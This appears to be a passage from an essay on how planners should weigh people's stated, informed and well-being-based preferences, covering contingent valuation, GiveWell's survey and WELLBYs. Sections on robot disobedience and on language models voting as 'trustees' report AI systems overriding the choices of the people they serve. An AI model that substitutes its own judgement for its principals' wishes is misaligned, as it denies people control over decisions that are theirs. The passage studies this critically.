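A vote at a fixed price removes these incentives. If the city asks who would pay £30 and goes by the majority, Ann votes yes, the others vote no, and none of them could do better by lying. In a survey, this works only if respondents think that their answers could affect the decision and that the government would collect the tax. The second question in the Exxon Valdez survey meets these conditions less well. Someone who has just agreed to pay $30 may refuse to pay $60 because she suspects the government would waste the difference, and Carson and colleagues think such answers lower the estimate.

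Voting loses information about how much people care. If the park were worth £80 to Ann and £20 to each of the others, it would be worth £120 in total but still lose by two votes to one. Contingent valuation recovers some of this information by quoting different prices to different groups.

The protection also fails once there are more than two options. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule picks one winner from voters' rankings, at least three options could win, and no single voter always decides, then some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting. Organised groups can do more damage than Ann. US regulators, for example, have received faked public comments.

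### Answers that ignore scale

Honest answers can also give the planner figures it can't use. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon paid for a study that asked three groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group heard that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000, and the third 200,000. *Scope Insensitivity* reports that their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A planner using the first group's average would value each bird at 4 cents, about 90 times the value it would get from the third group's.

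Economists call this scope insensitivity. Residents of four western US states also showed it when they would pay just 28% more to protect all 57 of those states' wilderness areas than to protect one. A common explanation is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and name a sum that expresses how they feel about it. Another is that they are paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which is much the same however many birds the cause saves.

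Arrow and colleagues noticed a flaw in the bird study. The survey described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents may have thought of both as a small fraction. The panel still thought the result raised serious questions.

Defenders of contingent valuation say that good surveys are more sensitive to scope. Critics had claimed that few studies tested for scope with separate groups of respondents, apart from those by Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but *Contingent Valuation Surveys* listed more than 30. Still, the problem persists. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) analysed what Norwegians would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic, and its main test gave an ambiguous result.

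### Answers that cost nothing

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment on two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. One group said whether they would give money to keep the rivers flowing, and the other had the chance to give it. Significantly more people offered money when the offer was hypothetical, but those who did named similar amounts in both groups. In another study, a survey overestimated how many strawberries people would buy by as much as 50%.

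A 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues pooled such comparisons from 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35, with some ratios far higher. Because the ratio varies so much, a planner can't reliably correct people's answers by dividing them by 1.35. It can't know whether a particular survey overstates willingness to pay by a third or several times over.

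In 2012 the economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends preferences as evidence) concluded that contingent valuation was hopeless. He pointed to hypothetical bias and to scope insensitivity, which he thought was the hardest problem to fix. He also objected that people demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the value depends on which of the two a survey measures. In his view, many respondents have no settled preference and make up an answer.

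The main reply is that a planner without a survey figure will in practice use a value close to zero. Carson and colleagues argue that if these values had been ignored, Exxon would have paid little or nothing for harming places that the public had set aside. That is a good argument against zero, but it does not show that $2.8 billion was right. Market researchers find that surveys predict people's preference between two products better than they predict how much people will pay. The panel therefore suggested a more modest use for surveys, in which respondents compare a new spill with a few standard ones that experts have already valued. Governments also still accept the method, and HM Treasury's 2026 manual includes it.

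### Asking people in Kenya and Ghana

GiveWell, a US organisation that recommends charities, has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give poor families cash. Until 2019 it relied on its staff's judgement. It then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people like those the programmes serve. Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) report the survey in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*. Interviewers spoke to 1,820 people in poor households across four areas of Kenya and Ghana. The respondents consumed $329 worth of goods a year on average, and fewer than half could read and write.

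In one part of the survey, respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and said what they would pay for a medicine that lowered the figure to 15. They could pay in instalments over the ten years. After adjusting for local prices, the average was $393 for a reduction of 5 in 1,000, so the value of preventing one death comes to

$393 ÷ 0.005 = about $78,600

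The figure for children under five was about $93,000. The adult figure was more than double what researchers would have predicted by using the preferred method to adjust survey results from rich countries for income.

Respondents found the question hard. Only about a third could say that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000, according to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), and the estimates leave out the 37% who failed checks on their understanding of risk. The amount people would pay also did not rise in proportion to the protection offered. People first offered a reduction of 5 in 1,000 in the risk of death would pay $452 on average, while those first offered 10 in 1,000 would pay $668. The implied value of preventing a death therefore falls from about $90,000 to $67,000 when the medicine in the question works better.

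Another part of the survey asked people to choose for their community. For example, programme A would save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while programme B would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers then raised the number of families in programme B, and 54% of respondents eventually switched to it. Another 8% had preferred it all along. The other 38% chose to save the extra child even against $10 million in cash. Some of them said life was sacred, and others doubted the cash would reach people or be well spent.

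An average needs a finite value for each person, and these answers don't provide one. The central estimate was that one child's life was worth 91 cash transfers, but the figure was 201 in Ghana, where about half of respondents never switched, and 15 in Kenya, where about a quarter never did. The same method implied that people over 40 had negative value. No respondent argued for that in interviews, and Redfern and colleagues interpret it only as a strong preference for saving the young.

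GiveWell counts benefits in units equal to doubling one person's consumption for a year. The table gives the value of preventing a death in those units.

| | Child under five | Person aged five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's weights after the survey | 100 | 100 |

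GiveWell moved towards the respondents' answers but stopped well short of them. GiveWell (2020) explained that it did not trust the survey to give a coherent picture of people's preferences, although it thought people in poverty had the most insight into what would help them. People's purchases also seemed to contradict the survey, since people in poor countries spend little on preventive medicine. GiveWell gave this evidence limited weight because people may not know how well the medicine works.

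GiveWell then surveyed about 70 of its largest donors to set weights for each age. Their answers counted for 60% of the result and one staff member's earlier figures for 10%. The other 30% came from a count of the years of life lost, used partly in place of the Kenyan and Ghanaian answers. The weights GiveWell (2025) published include 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. They still start from the average of 100 that it adopted after the survey.

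Giving the answers of 70 donors more weight than those of 1,820 of the people concerned is defensible if the answers are only evidence, because evidence from people who misread the risks should count for less. It is harder to defend if poor people are entitled to decide how to trade lives against income in their own communities. In that case the donors should not count for more, though they could reply that it is their money.

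IDinsight tried to improve the questions in 2025, with pilots in Kenya and India. Interviewers gave people time to think, asked them to explain the question back, and warned them that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused any number of cash transfers in exchange for a child's life. Many explained this as a moral commitment, so at least some of the refusals in 2019 probably did not come from confusion. IDinsight recommended keeping the willingness-to-pay questions from 2019.

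The 2019 survey's effect on GiveWell's funding is unclear. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the survey with moving money towards health programmes, but GiveWell wrote at the time that its new weights had no major effect on that year's recommendations.

### Vegetables on request

A city that follows what people say they want would order 700 vegetable boxes and 300 boxes of ready meals. At least 300 households would receive vegetables despite having chosen ready meals when they had the choice. The city could say that these households are like Frankfurt's reluctant addict, and that it is helping them eat the way they wish they wanted to.

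That can't be true of all of them. Only 200 of the households that took ready meals wished afterwards that they had taken vegetables, so at least 100 of those that asked for vegetables still preferred ready meals after learning the facts and thinking it over. They may have ticked "vegetables" to please the council, or because they hoped to cook more than they do. Food boxes are also a poor case for relying on statements, because the city can see which box people take.

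The city could ask households for a commitment, such as signing up for three months of vegetables with no swaps. Households that want help against their own habits could say yes, and those that were only being polite would probably say no.

For other decisions, the city has little to go on except what people say. For example, households' choices of box don't show whether the city should pay more for vegetables from farms that keep fertiliser out of the river, a question it may want to answer. The city could follow the panel's advice by describing the river, naming a tax of £2 a month, and holding a vote.

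## The case for correcting preferences before following them

A family believes a false rumour that the tap water is poisoned. It buys bottled water every week and, in a council survey, asks for more shops that sell it. The family's choices agree with its statements, but both depend on the rumour. A planner that followed informed preferences would ask what the family would want if it knew the water was safe. The planner could then act against what people want today without imposing its own idea of a good life, because it would still be judging by each person's own wants.

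### What a person would want with the facts

Harsanyi thought a person's own preferences should decide what is good for him, but he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person shows in his behaviour, even if they come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted the planner to count only true preferences, because he thought it absurd to have the same duty to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones.

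In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and a desire is rational if it survives. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit her at the age of four might lose her fear by thinking often about how rarely dogs bite. If she still didn't want a dog afterwards, that preference would be rational. Brandt allowed only facts and logic into the process, so a therapist could not try to change her preference by praising dog owners.

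A fully informed person may want different things simply because she is informed. Someone who knows every street in a city has no use for the map that a lost tourist needs. Peter Railton dealt with this in 1986 by asking what a person's informed self would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

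### What everyone would want

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in 2004. He began with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. If you know the diamond is in box B, you serve Fred better by giving him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The system would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

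The proposal depends on how much people would agree. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) raises the same issue for theories that define moral facts by what idealised advisers would prefer. If the advisers can still rank the options differently, someone has to decide how to combine their rankings. Two people who know everything relevant about euthanasia might still disagree about whether to legalise it. A planner that acted only when people agreed would then leave the existing law in place, which favours whoever likes it.

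### Informed but hostile preferences

Knowing the facts doesn't always make people kinder. Suppose 90 residents of a town would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from a ban that kept the other 10 out of the park, and those 10 would each lose 5 units. A planner that counted everything would weigh a gain of 90 against a loss of 50 and impose the ban.

Harsanyi avoided this result by excluding preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are a person's true preferences. He held that utilitarians' obligations to other people come from goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count. In the park example, the ban would then produce a loss of 50 units and no gain.

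This exclusion is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's view that each person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them, since nothing in the spiteful person's preferences supports it. It also requires the planner to identify hostile preferences, and Harsanyi knew of no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. For example, a man who wants his landlord to pay more tax may be envious, or he may think the tax system is unfair.

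In *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in the 1980s, Goodin (2010) looks within people's own preferences for reasons to exclude such preferences. "Laundering" means removing some preferences before the planner adds them up. The usual alternative is to count every preference and rely on rights to block the worst results. Goodin objects that although a right to use the park would stop the ban, the town would already have disrespected the ten residents by counting other people's wish to humiliate them.

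One of Goodin's reasons is that people may agree to give up their wishes to meddle in others' lives if everyone else does the same. Another is that people have preferences about their own preferences. Frankfurt's reluctant addict, for example, wants not to want the drug. Sometimes these preferences are only implicit. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt usually has plans that depend on staying alive, so the planner can discount his refusal.

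Goodin even argues that a sadist implicitly wants society to respect his victims, because humiliating a person would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog if nobody recognised the person's greater dignity. This seems too clever, since the sadist may want society both to recognise his victims' dignity and to let him violate it. The argument from mutual forbearance is more convincing, but mainly where everyone has something to fear, because a secure majority of 90 might see no reason to agree to restrain themselves.

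Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, argues for much less filtering. Economists who study taxes usually assume that people care only about their own consumption and leisure. Manski wants social welfare functions to express the full variety of people's actual preferences, including social preferences about how others fare and deontological preferences about how someone acts, regardless of the consequences. For example, a voter may want people with equal incomes to pay equal tax even if another system would raise more money. Manski complains that moral philosophers have given themselves the authority to decide what the general welfare is, whatever members of society think.

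Manski acknowledges that some people favour discrimination, and his framework can include their preferences too. A planner that added up everyone's satisfaction, including theirs, would impose the park ban. Manski's argument is a good reason to count the voter's views about fair taxes, which economists often leave out. A planner could count those views and still exclude malicious preferences, but that would be an ethical judgement that some members of society reject.

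### Costs that buyers impose on themselves

An internality is a cost that a person's choice imposes on them and that they fail to take into account. Suppose a good costs $4 to make and sells for $4, and every buyer would pay $5 for it. On informed reflection, it is worth $3 to some buyers and $5 to the rest. Each mistaken buyer loses $1 by buying it, and each of the others gains $1.

If a share m of the buyers are mistaken, blocking the sale changes welfare, in dollars per buyer, by

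m × 1 − (1 − m) × 1 = 2m − 1

A ban produces a net gain only if more than half of the buyers are mistaken. If 60 out of 100 are mistaken, it saves them $60 and costs the others $40, for a net gain of $20. If only 40 are mistaken, it leaves the group $20 worse off.

The threshold depends on the size of the mistake. If the good were worth only $1 to the mistaken buyers, each would lose $3, and a ban would help as long as more than a quarter of buyers were mistaken. A ban may also harm buyers directly, because people like to choose for themselves. Harsanyi gave free choice a value separate from its results when he discussed how demanding moral rules should be. If each buyer in the original example valued the choice at 20 cents, a ban would help only if more than 60% were mistaken.

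Sales figures don't show the planner how many buyers are mistaken, since both groups would pay $5. A tax can't separate them either, because everyone would still buy if it were under $1 and nobody would if it were over $1. The planner could explain the facts to a random sample of buyers and see how many would still pay more than $4. Without such a test, it would have to rely on the judgement of officials, who also make mistakes.

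### Nudges and AI advisers

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler remedy, the nudge. A nudge predictably affects what people choose by changing how they encounter their options, without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves".

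A nudge can do better than a ban because the buyers who aren't mistaken can ignore it. Suppose a warning label puts off half of the mistaken buyers and 5% of the others. The table shows the effect on 100 buyers in the original example.

| | 60 mistaken buyers | 40 mistaken buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | $20 gain | $20 loss |
| Warning label | $28 gain | $17 gain |

The label helps in both cases, so the planner doesn't need to know whether the mistaken buyers are a majority. But if the label put off both groups equally, it would have the same weakness as the ban.

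An adviser that could tell the two groups apart would do better still, since it could warn only the mistaken buyers. In a 2024 article on paternalistic AI, Sunstein describes "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose products and could reduce internalities by correcting for missing information and behavioural biases. Because people care about different things, he wants them to stay free to reject the advice. He also warns that the systems may themselves be biased, and that companies could use them to exploit customers' mistakes.

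### When an assistant should disobey

An AI assistant that acts on corrected preferences will sometimes disobey the person it serves. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when this helps. In their model, a person gives a series of orders to a robot (meaning any autonomous system), which decides each time whether to obey. The two have the same goal, but only the person knows how much she cares about each feature of the options, so the robot has to infer this from her orders.

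She also makes mistakes. The probability that she orders option a is proportional to

exp(Q(a)/β)

Q(a) is how good option a is for her, and β (beta) measures how erratic she is. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best option, and when it is very large, her orders are close to random. Suppose a box of vegetables is worth 6 to her this week and a box of ready meals is worth 5. With β at 1, she orders vegetables about 73% of the time. A robot that always obeys would bring her the worse box 27% of the time, while a robot that had learned what she cares about would always bring vegetables.

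Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the person, acting on its best estimate of what she wants, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if she never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for her. Its eventual advantage over an obedient robot is larger when the person is more erratic, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

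These results can reverse if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the woman orders ready meals because her oven is broken, but the model covers only taste and nutrition. The robot may treat a sensible order as a slip and bring vegetables. In simulations, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with a correct model, probably because extra features can make almost any order look sensible. They still did better than robots that always obeyed.

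A wrong estimate of how erratic the person is can be less harmful. If the robot uses the maximum likelihood method, which picks the preferences that would make her orders most probable, it acts the same way however erratic it assumes she is. Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. It obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it would have chosen the same action if each order were the only one it had seen. If it would often have done something else, its model is probably missing a feature and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

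The proofs assume that people's mistakes are random. If the woman orders ready meals every week, she may prefer them, or she may be repeating a mistake. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer can't learn from someone's behaviour alone both how rational she is and what she wants. The observer must already have some view of what counts as a mistake. The model also measures success only by how well the result suits her, so it gives no weight to any right she has to decide what is delivered to her.

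### Language models as delegates and trustees

In political theory, a delegate votes as the people she represents would vote, while a trustee votes for what she judges best for them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues compared the two roles using language models in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025). They had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each one.

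Ten of the policies were contested, including a higher minimum wage, stricter regulation of abortion, universal healthcare and more immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five: restricting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping fluoride in the water, requiring vaccination for public school, and not raising most tariffs. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in mind, and called this the model's default.

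As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well the person would fare after a yes and after a no. In one version it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee voted for whichever option had the higher total. Suppose a policy scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70 in six successive periods, and rejecting it scores 60, 55, 50, 50, 50 and 50. If α is 1, so all periods count equally, the totals are 360 and 315, so the trustee votes yes. If α is 0.3, the totals are about 63 and 83, so it votes no. A second version used one short-term and one long-term score.

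On contested policies, trustees that weighted the long term heavily voted more in line with the models' defaults, which tended to be liberal. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, while Claude Sonnet's match rate rose from 57% to 72%. The two smaller models changed less. Across all four, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the change came from Republican and poorer voters.

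| Votes matching the model's default on contested policies | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Where experts agree, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' overall agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87%. One exception was GPT-4o mini, whose agreement with experts on tariffs fell from 64% to 3%, partly because its answers depended on the wording.

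Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. But the models' defaults matched the experts on all five of those policies. A trustee that moved towards the model's default on every policy would look well informed on fluoride and biased on immigration, so the study can't show that thinking about the long term improved any vote. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the trustees served their interests or whether the voters would have come to agree with them. Companies have since replaced all four models with stronger ones, and the size of the bias may have changed, but a planner could still mistake a model's default for a person's informed preference.

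### Whether there is a true preference to find

Correcting a preference makes sense only if the person has, or would have, a better one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there always is one. They describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others already had the mug and could sell it. The median chooser valued the mug at $3.12, and the median seller at $7.12. Both groups could go home with either the mug or money, so the difference looks irrational, but nothing shows which valuation is mistaken.

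In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. The workers knew what apples and chocolate bars were like, so a planner couldn't resolve the inconsistency by giving them more information.

Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues think this amounts to imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences would emerge if the planner could remove the shell. They object that behavioural economists take this inner agent's rationality for granted and do not explain psychologically how it reasons. But they accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as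 paying more for the same electricity. Sugden's own alternative is to give people more opportunities, whether or not their preferences are consistent.

One reply is that the planner doesn't need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It defends correcting preferences on the structural account. For example, if a woman is saving for a house but also pays for a gym she never visits, the planner can ask which of these preferences fits the rest of what she wants. That works for the gym, but a student could not work out from consistency alone whether the mug is worth $3.12 or $7.12. Some economists also make weaker claims than the ones the critics attack. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), the three critics acknowledge that Daniel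 Hausman, whose book they had discussed, does not fully endorse the approach.

In the mid-1990s, two philosophers raised a different objection, which applies even if everyone's preferences are consistent. David Sobel argued that nobody could be fully informed about every life open to her, because some experiences depend on ignorance of others. Living in an Amish community may feel the way it does partly because one has never known anything else, so someone who had already tried city life couldn't learn first-hand what that is like. Connie Rosati added that even if a person could take in all this information, she might change so much that her advice would no longer have authority for the person she used to be.

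These arguments are strongest against theories that define a whole good life by what a fully informed self would want. A planner usually faces a smaller question, such as whether a family would still buy bottled water after seeing the test results, and the family can answer it without becoming different people. Rosati's own later work suggests answering the problem of authority by idealising a person only in ways she would accept in ordinary good conditions. Franklin and colleagues similarly treat calm, information and time for reflection as standards that people may or may not endorse. This reply is less help to Yudkowsky's proposal, which idealises people much further beyond what they are like now.

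### Six hundred vegetable boxes

A city that follows informed preferences would order 600 vegetable boxes and 400 boxes of ready meals. Compared with following choices, this changes the box only for the 200 households that regretted taking ready meals. The city could inform people and ask them again, so it didn't have to imagine ideal versions of anyone.

The city should not stop offering ready meals. A ban would help the 200 households that regret choosing them but harm the 400 that still want them, so it would do more harm than good if each household gained or lost the same amount. The city could instead make vegetables the default and let any household swap for free. That would help the 200 if they tend to keep whatever arrives, and the 400 could still get ready meals by ticking a box.

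Knowing when to stop correcting would be harder. By the well-being measure, at least 200 of the households that still want ready meals would do better with vegetables. The city could decide that they haven't reflected properly and send them another leaflet. If it kept doing this until they agreed with the measure, it would be following the measure and not their preferences. It could avoid this by deciding in advance what information it will give and how long it will wait, and then accepting the households' answer.

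## The case for aiming at well-being rather than preferences

Some economists and philosophers think the city should drop the leaflets and openly follow its well-being measure. They hold that the planner's job is to make people's lives go better, and that what people want is at most evidence of what would do that, so the planner should use better evidence if there is any.

One reason to aim at well-being is that wanting something usually involves a prediction. A man who takes a better-paid job with a long commute has to guess how the commute will make him feel. *Life satisfaction and sustainability* argues that people are not experts on how hypothetical changes would affect them, but are the only experts on how their present lives feel. A planner can therefore ask thousands of people how their lives are going and work out statistically which circumstances help.

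Choices can also mislead when people care about the act of choosing. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who would like someone else to give her all of a sum of money. If the decision is hers, she feels responsible and splits it equally. A planner that copied her choice would also split the money, and she would be less happy than if it had given her all of it.

### Three accounts of well-being

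The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels at the time. He proposed measuring experienced utility by rating each moment and adding up the ratings. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but remained painful. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. Kahneman's explanation was that people remember the worst moment and the end, and largely ignore how long an experience lasted.

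The economist Richard Layard argued that government policy should aim at people's happiness. He thought that when a worker puts in longer hours for a raise, his colleagues feel poorer by comparison and work longer too, so everyone ends up with less free time and little extra happiness. He compared this to pollution and thought taxes could discourage it. A planner that looked only at choices would conclude that these workers wanted the longer hours.

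The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum think the planner should look at what people are able to do and be, which they call capabilities. In Sen's best-known example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, friendship, play and control over one's surroundings, and wants governments to guarantee everyone a minimum of each. Sen prefers to leave the list to public debate. Surveys can measure some capabilities, and *Social and Individual Subjective Wellbeing and Capabilities in Chile* measures eleven this way, but the planner still has to decide how much weight to give health relative to, say, political participation.

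A planner could instead aim at objective goods. In 1975 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thought the man had a stronger claim to other people's help with getting food than with building the monument, even though he wanted the monument more. A planner that followed this view would rank needs by how urgent they are, not by how strongly people feel about them.

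These accounts can require different policies. Suppose an old man can't leave his fourth-floor flat because the building has no lift, but he is cheerful and says he doesn't mind. A planner that aimed at capabilities would install a lift, while one that aimed at happiness might find little to improve.

### People who have learned to want little

The old man may have stopped wanting to go out because he can't. Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often adjust this way, and take pleasure in small mercies because hoping for more would be too painful. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty of the widows did. Sen thought the widows were no healthier, but had learned to expect so little that they no longer saw their condition as something to complain about.

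This is a serious problem for a planner that follows preferences, because it will give least to the people who have learned from their circumstances to ask for least. Informing the widows may not help, since they could know all the medical facts and still not think they deserved better. The argument also counts against happiness measures, which depend on what the same women say about their lives. It therefore supports capabilities and objective goods more than Kahneman's or Layard's approach. Some economists, including Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, whom *Determinants of Well-Being* cites, have tried to reconcile preference-based welfare with adaptation.

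The philosopher Serene Khader replied in 2011 that outsiders often mistake a sensible bargain for a damaged preference. A woman who lets her husband eat first may know that she is hungry. If he is the only earner and could throw her out, she may be protecting herself and her children as best she can. Uma Narayan had made a similar point about a community of women in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. The women could describe its discomforts in detail, but they also valued the standing it gave them and knew what they would lose by refusing.

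If the woman is making a bargain, a planner that bans the arrangement takes away her best option and leaves the others as bad as before. Offering her a wage or a safe place to live would help her whether she has adapted or is bargaining, and her response would help show which. Khader still thought planners could question a preference if it conflicts with basic flourishing and people would probably give it up under better conditions, as long as the planners worked this out with the people concerned.

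### The price of a point of life satisfaction

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) shows how a planner can put a monetary value on changes in well-being. Its unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial finds that a policy raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000, or £2,600 per person per year.

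Two government economists explain the figure in a paper marked as not being government policy. MacLennan and Stead (2021), in *Wellbeing discussion paper*, took the midpoint of two estimates. The first starts from the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, which the government valued at £70,158 in 2019 prices. They assumed that a person in full health would rate her life at 8, and that a person who rated it at 1 would be indifferent between living and dying. A QALY is then worth seven points for a year, and one point is worth

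£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

The second estimate starts from a study in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, with a coefficient of 1.96. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, an extra pound then adds 1.96 ÷ 30,673 points. At that rate, a whole point costs

£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = about £15,600

which they rounded up to £16,000.

Both estimates depend on debatable choices. Some research puts the point of indifference between life and death at about 2, which would raise the first estimate to about £11,700. The second could change far more. MacLennan and Stead report that the most robust estimates of income's long-run effect have a coefficient between 0.35 and 0.50. At 0.35, one point for a year would be worth around £80,000, more than the government's value for an entire year of healthy life. MacLennan and Stead considered this implausibly high and wanted a figure consistent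 with values the government already used. The QALY value comes from a survey of what people would pay to reduce risks to their lives and health, so a planner that uses the WELLBY to avoid stated preferences still partly relies on them.

The Treasury's guidance includes an illustrative appraisal of two programmes for patients in deprived areas whose doctors have referred them for support.

| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
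|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | £2,000 | £550 |
| Gain in life satisfaction at first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gain later in the year | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average gain over the year | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Cost per WELLBY | £3,158 | £1,000 |

Programme 1 does more for each patient, but Programme 2 produces more well-being from a fixed budget. With £110,000, the planner could put 55 people through Programme 1 and gain about 35 WELLBYs, or put 200 people through Programme 2 and gain 110. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the gains from either programme would be worth far more than it costs. The planner can make this comparison without asking patients which programme they would prefer.

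The method can give different answers from asking people what they would pay. Researchers for the company Anglian Water compared the life satisfaction of customers who had been flooded with that of customers who had not. Using the WELLBY, the Treasury puts the cost of sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property, whereas a stated-preference survey had put it at £101,500. The well-being figure was also higher for the two other kinds of flooding. The Treasury suggests this may be because survey respondents were asked about reducing a hypothetical risk, while the well-being figures came from people who had actually been flooded.

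The WELLBY is still in official use. HM Treasury's February 2026 manual describes it and refers officials to the 2021 guidance for the latest value. In June 2026, an MP asked Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, whether she planned to update that guidance. She replied that the new manual reaffirmed the importance of well-being, but did not promise an update (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

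### Choosing the less happy option

If people always chose what they thought would make them happiest, a planner that aimed at happiness would disagree with them only when they predicted badly. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose this way. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. Respondents read about pairs of options, such as a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would give them the happier or more satisfying life.

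The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, and when they differed, it was mostly in the same direction. In Denver, 12% of respondents thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% said the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. The disagreement was largest for some of the decisions that mattered most to students. Of those who expected a difference in happiness, 35% thought they would be happier following their interests than pursuing a practical career but would choose the practical career. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% gave conflicting answers.

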